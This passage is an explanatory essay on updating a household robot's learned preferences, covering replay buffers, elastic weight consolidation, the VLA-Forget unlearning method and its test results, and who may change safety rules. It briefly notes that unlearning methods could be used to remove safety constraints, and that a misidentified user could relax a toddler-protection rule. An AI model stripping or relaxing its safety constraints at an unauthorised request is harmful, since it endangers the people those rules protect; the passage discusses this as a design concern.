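### Outdated lessons in the training data

Updating the record doesn't remove old lessons from a replay buffer. Suppose the policy gives each mug a score, with +1 for outward and −1 for inward. If 20% of the handle examples in training are old and the rest are new, a squared-error loss settles at

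0.2 × (+1) + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

The robot leans towards the new preference but doesn't fully adopt it.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) has a similar problem. If a single weight with an old value of +1 and an importance of 1 sets the score, training it towards −1 ends at (λ − 1)/(λ + 1), where λ is the penalty strength. The weight ends at 0 when λ = 1. When λ = 3 it ends at +0.5, so the robot still favours outward handles however long the new training lasts.

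Dating each lesson would make the replay buffer easy to fix, because the program could drop every handle lesson from before the change. Dates would help less with EWC, which combines all the old lessons into one importance estimate per weight. The manufacturer would have to recalculate the estimates from lessons that still apply, or store separate estimates for each preference. With distillation, the manufacturer could stop using the old teacher's outputs for situations that involve handles.

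A policy that takes instructions offers a better solution. If each stored demonstration includes the words "handle outward" or "handle inward", the old demonstrations are still correct examples of what "outward" means. The robot can keep replaying them, and only the record of what the grandmother wants has to change. The robot would also be ready if she changed her mind again. This works only if the policy follows the words, which current vision-language-action models (VLAs) often fail to do.

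### Removing a behaviour on purpose

Sometimes the robot shouldn't keep the old behaviour in any form, because it's dangerous or reveals something private. The removal method in *VLA-Forget* uses three sets of examples: behaviour to remove, behaviour to keep, and similar situations that the removal mustn't affect. Training makes the policy worse at reproducing the unwanted behaviour and penalises changes to the rest. The method edits the visual encoder first, then the connecting network, then selected upper layers of the language model. The edits are in adapters, so the manufacturer can undo them.

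In tests on OpenVLA, VLA-Forget suppressed unwanted examples about as well as a cruder method that mainly trained the model to get them wrong, but task success was 78% with VLA-Forget and 40% with the cruder method. VLA-Forget still reduced accuracy by 0.21 on the actions it was meant to preserve. When the researchers compressed the edited model to 4-bit weights, its rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 5% to 8%, so some of the suppressed behaviour returned.

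These tests did not cover users' preferences, only unwanted responses to instructions, such as picking up a red cup when asked for a blue one. The paper does not guarantee that the behaviour is gone, and warns that repeated removals could gradually damage the policy. For an ordinary change of taste, editing the record is safer and easier to reverse.

### Who may change what

*VLA-Forget* also warns that people could use such methods to remove safety constraints. A robot therefore needs to know whether someone has asked for a change and whether that person is entitled to make it.

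The grandmother should be able to change her preference about handles, and the robot should need at most one question to confirm the change. If her grandson asks for handles inward, the robot should update his preferences and leave hers alone. PAHF keeps each user's notes separate, so one person can't accidentally overwrite another's. But the family shares one cupboard, and separate notes don't determine whose preference applies there. Bärmann and colleagues leave conflicts between users to future work.

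A safety rule may protect someone who isn't giving the orders. If the grandson tells the robot to hurry up three evenings in a row, a program that detects changed preferences could record faster movement as the household's new preference, even near the toddler. Safety rules should therefore be exempt from automatic updates and expiry times.

One sensible policy would let anyone in the home make a safety rule stricter but let only the toddler's parents relax it. The robot would first explain the change and ask them to confirm it. Nobody in the home should be able to relax the limits in the fixed controller. None of these studies tested such a policy, and the robot would need to recognise people reliably. If it mistook the grandson for one of the parents, it could relax the rule and record the change as authorised.
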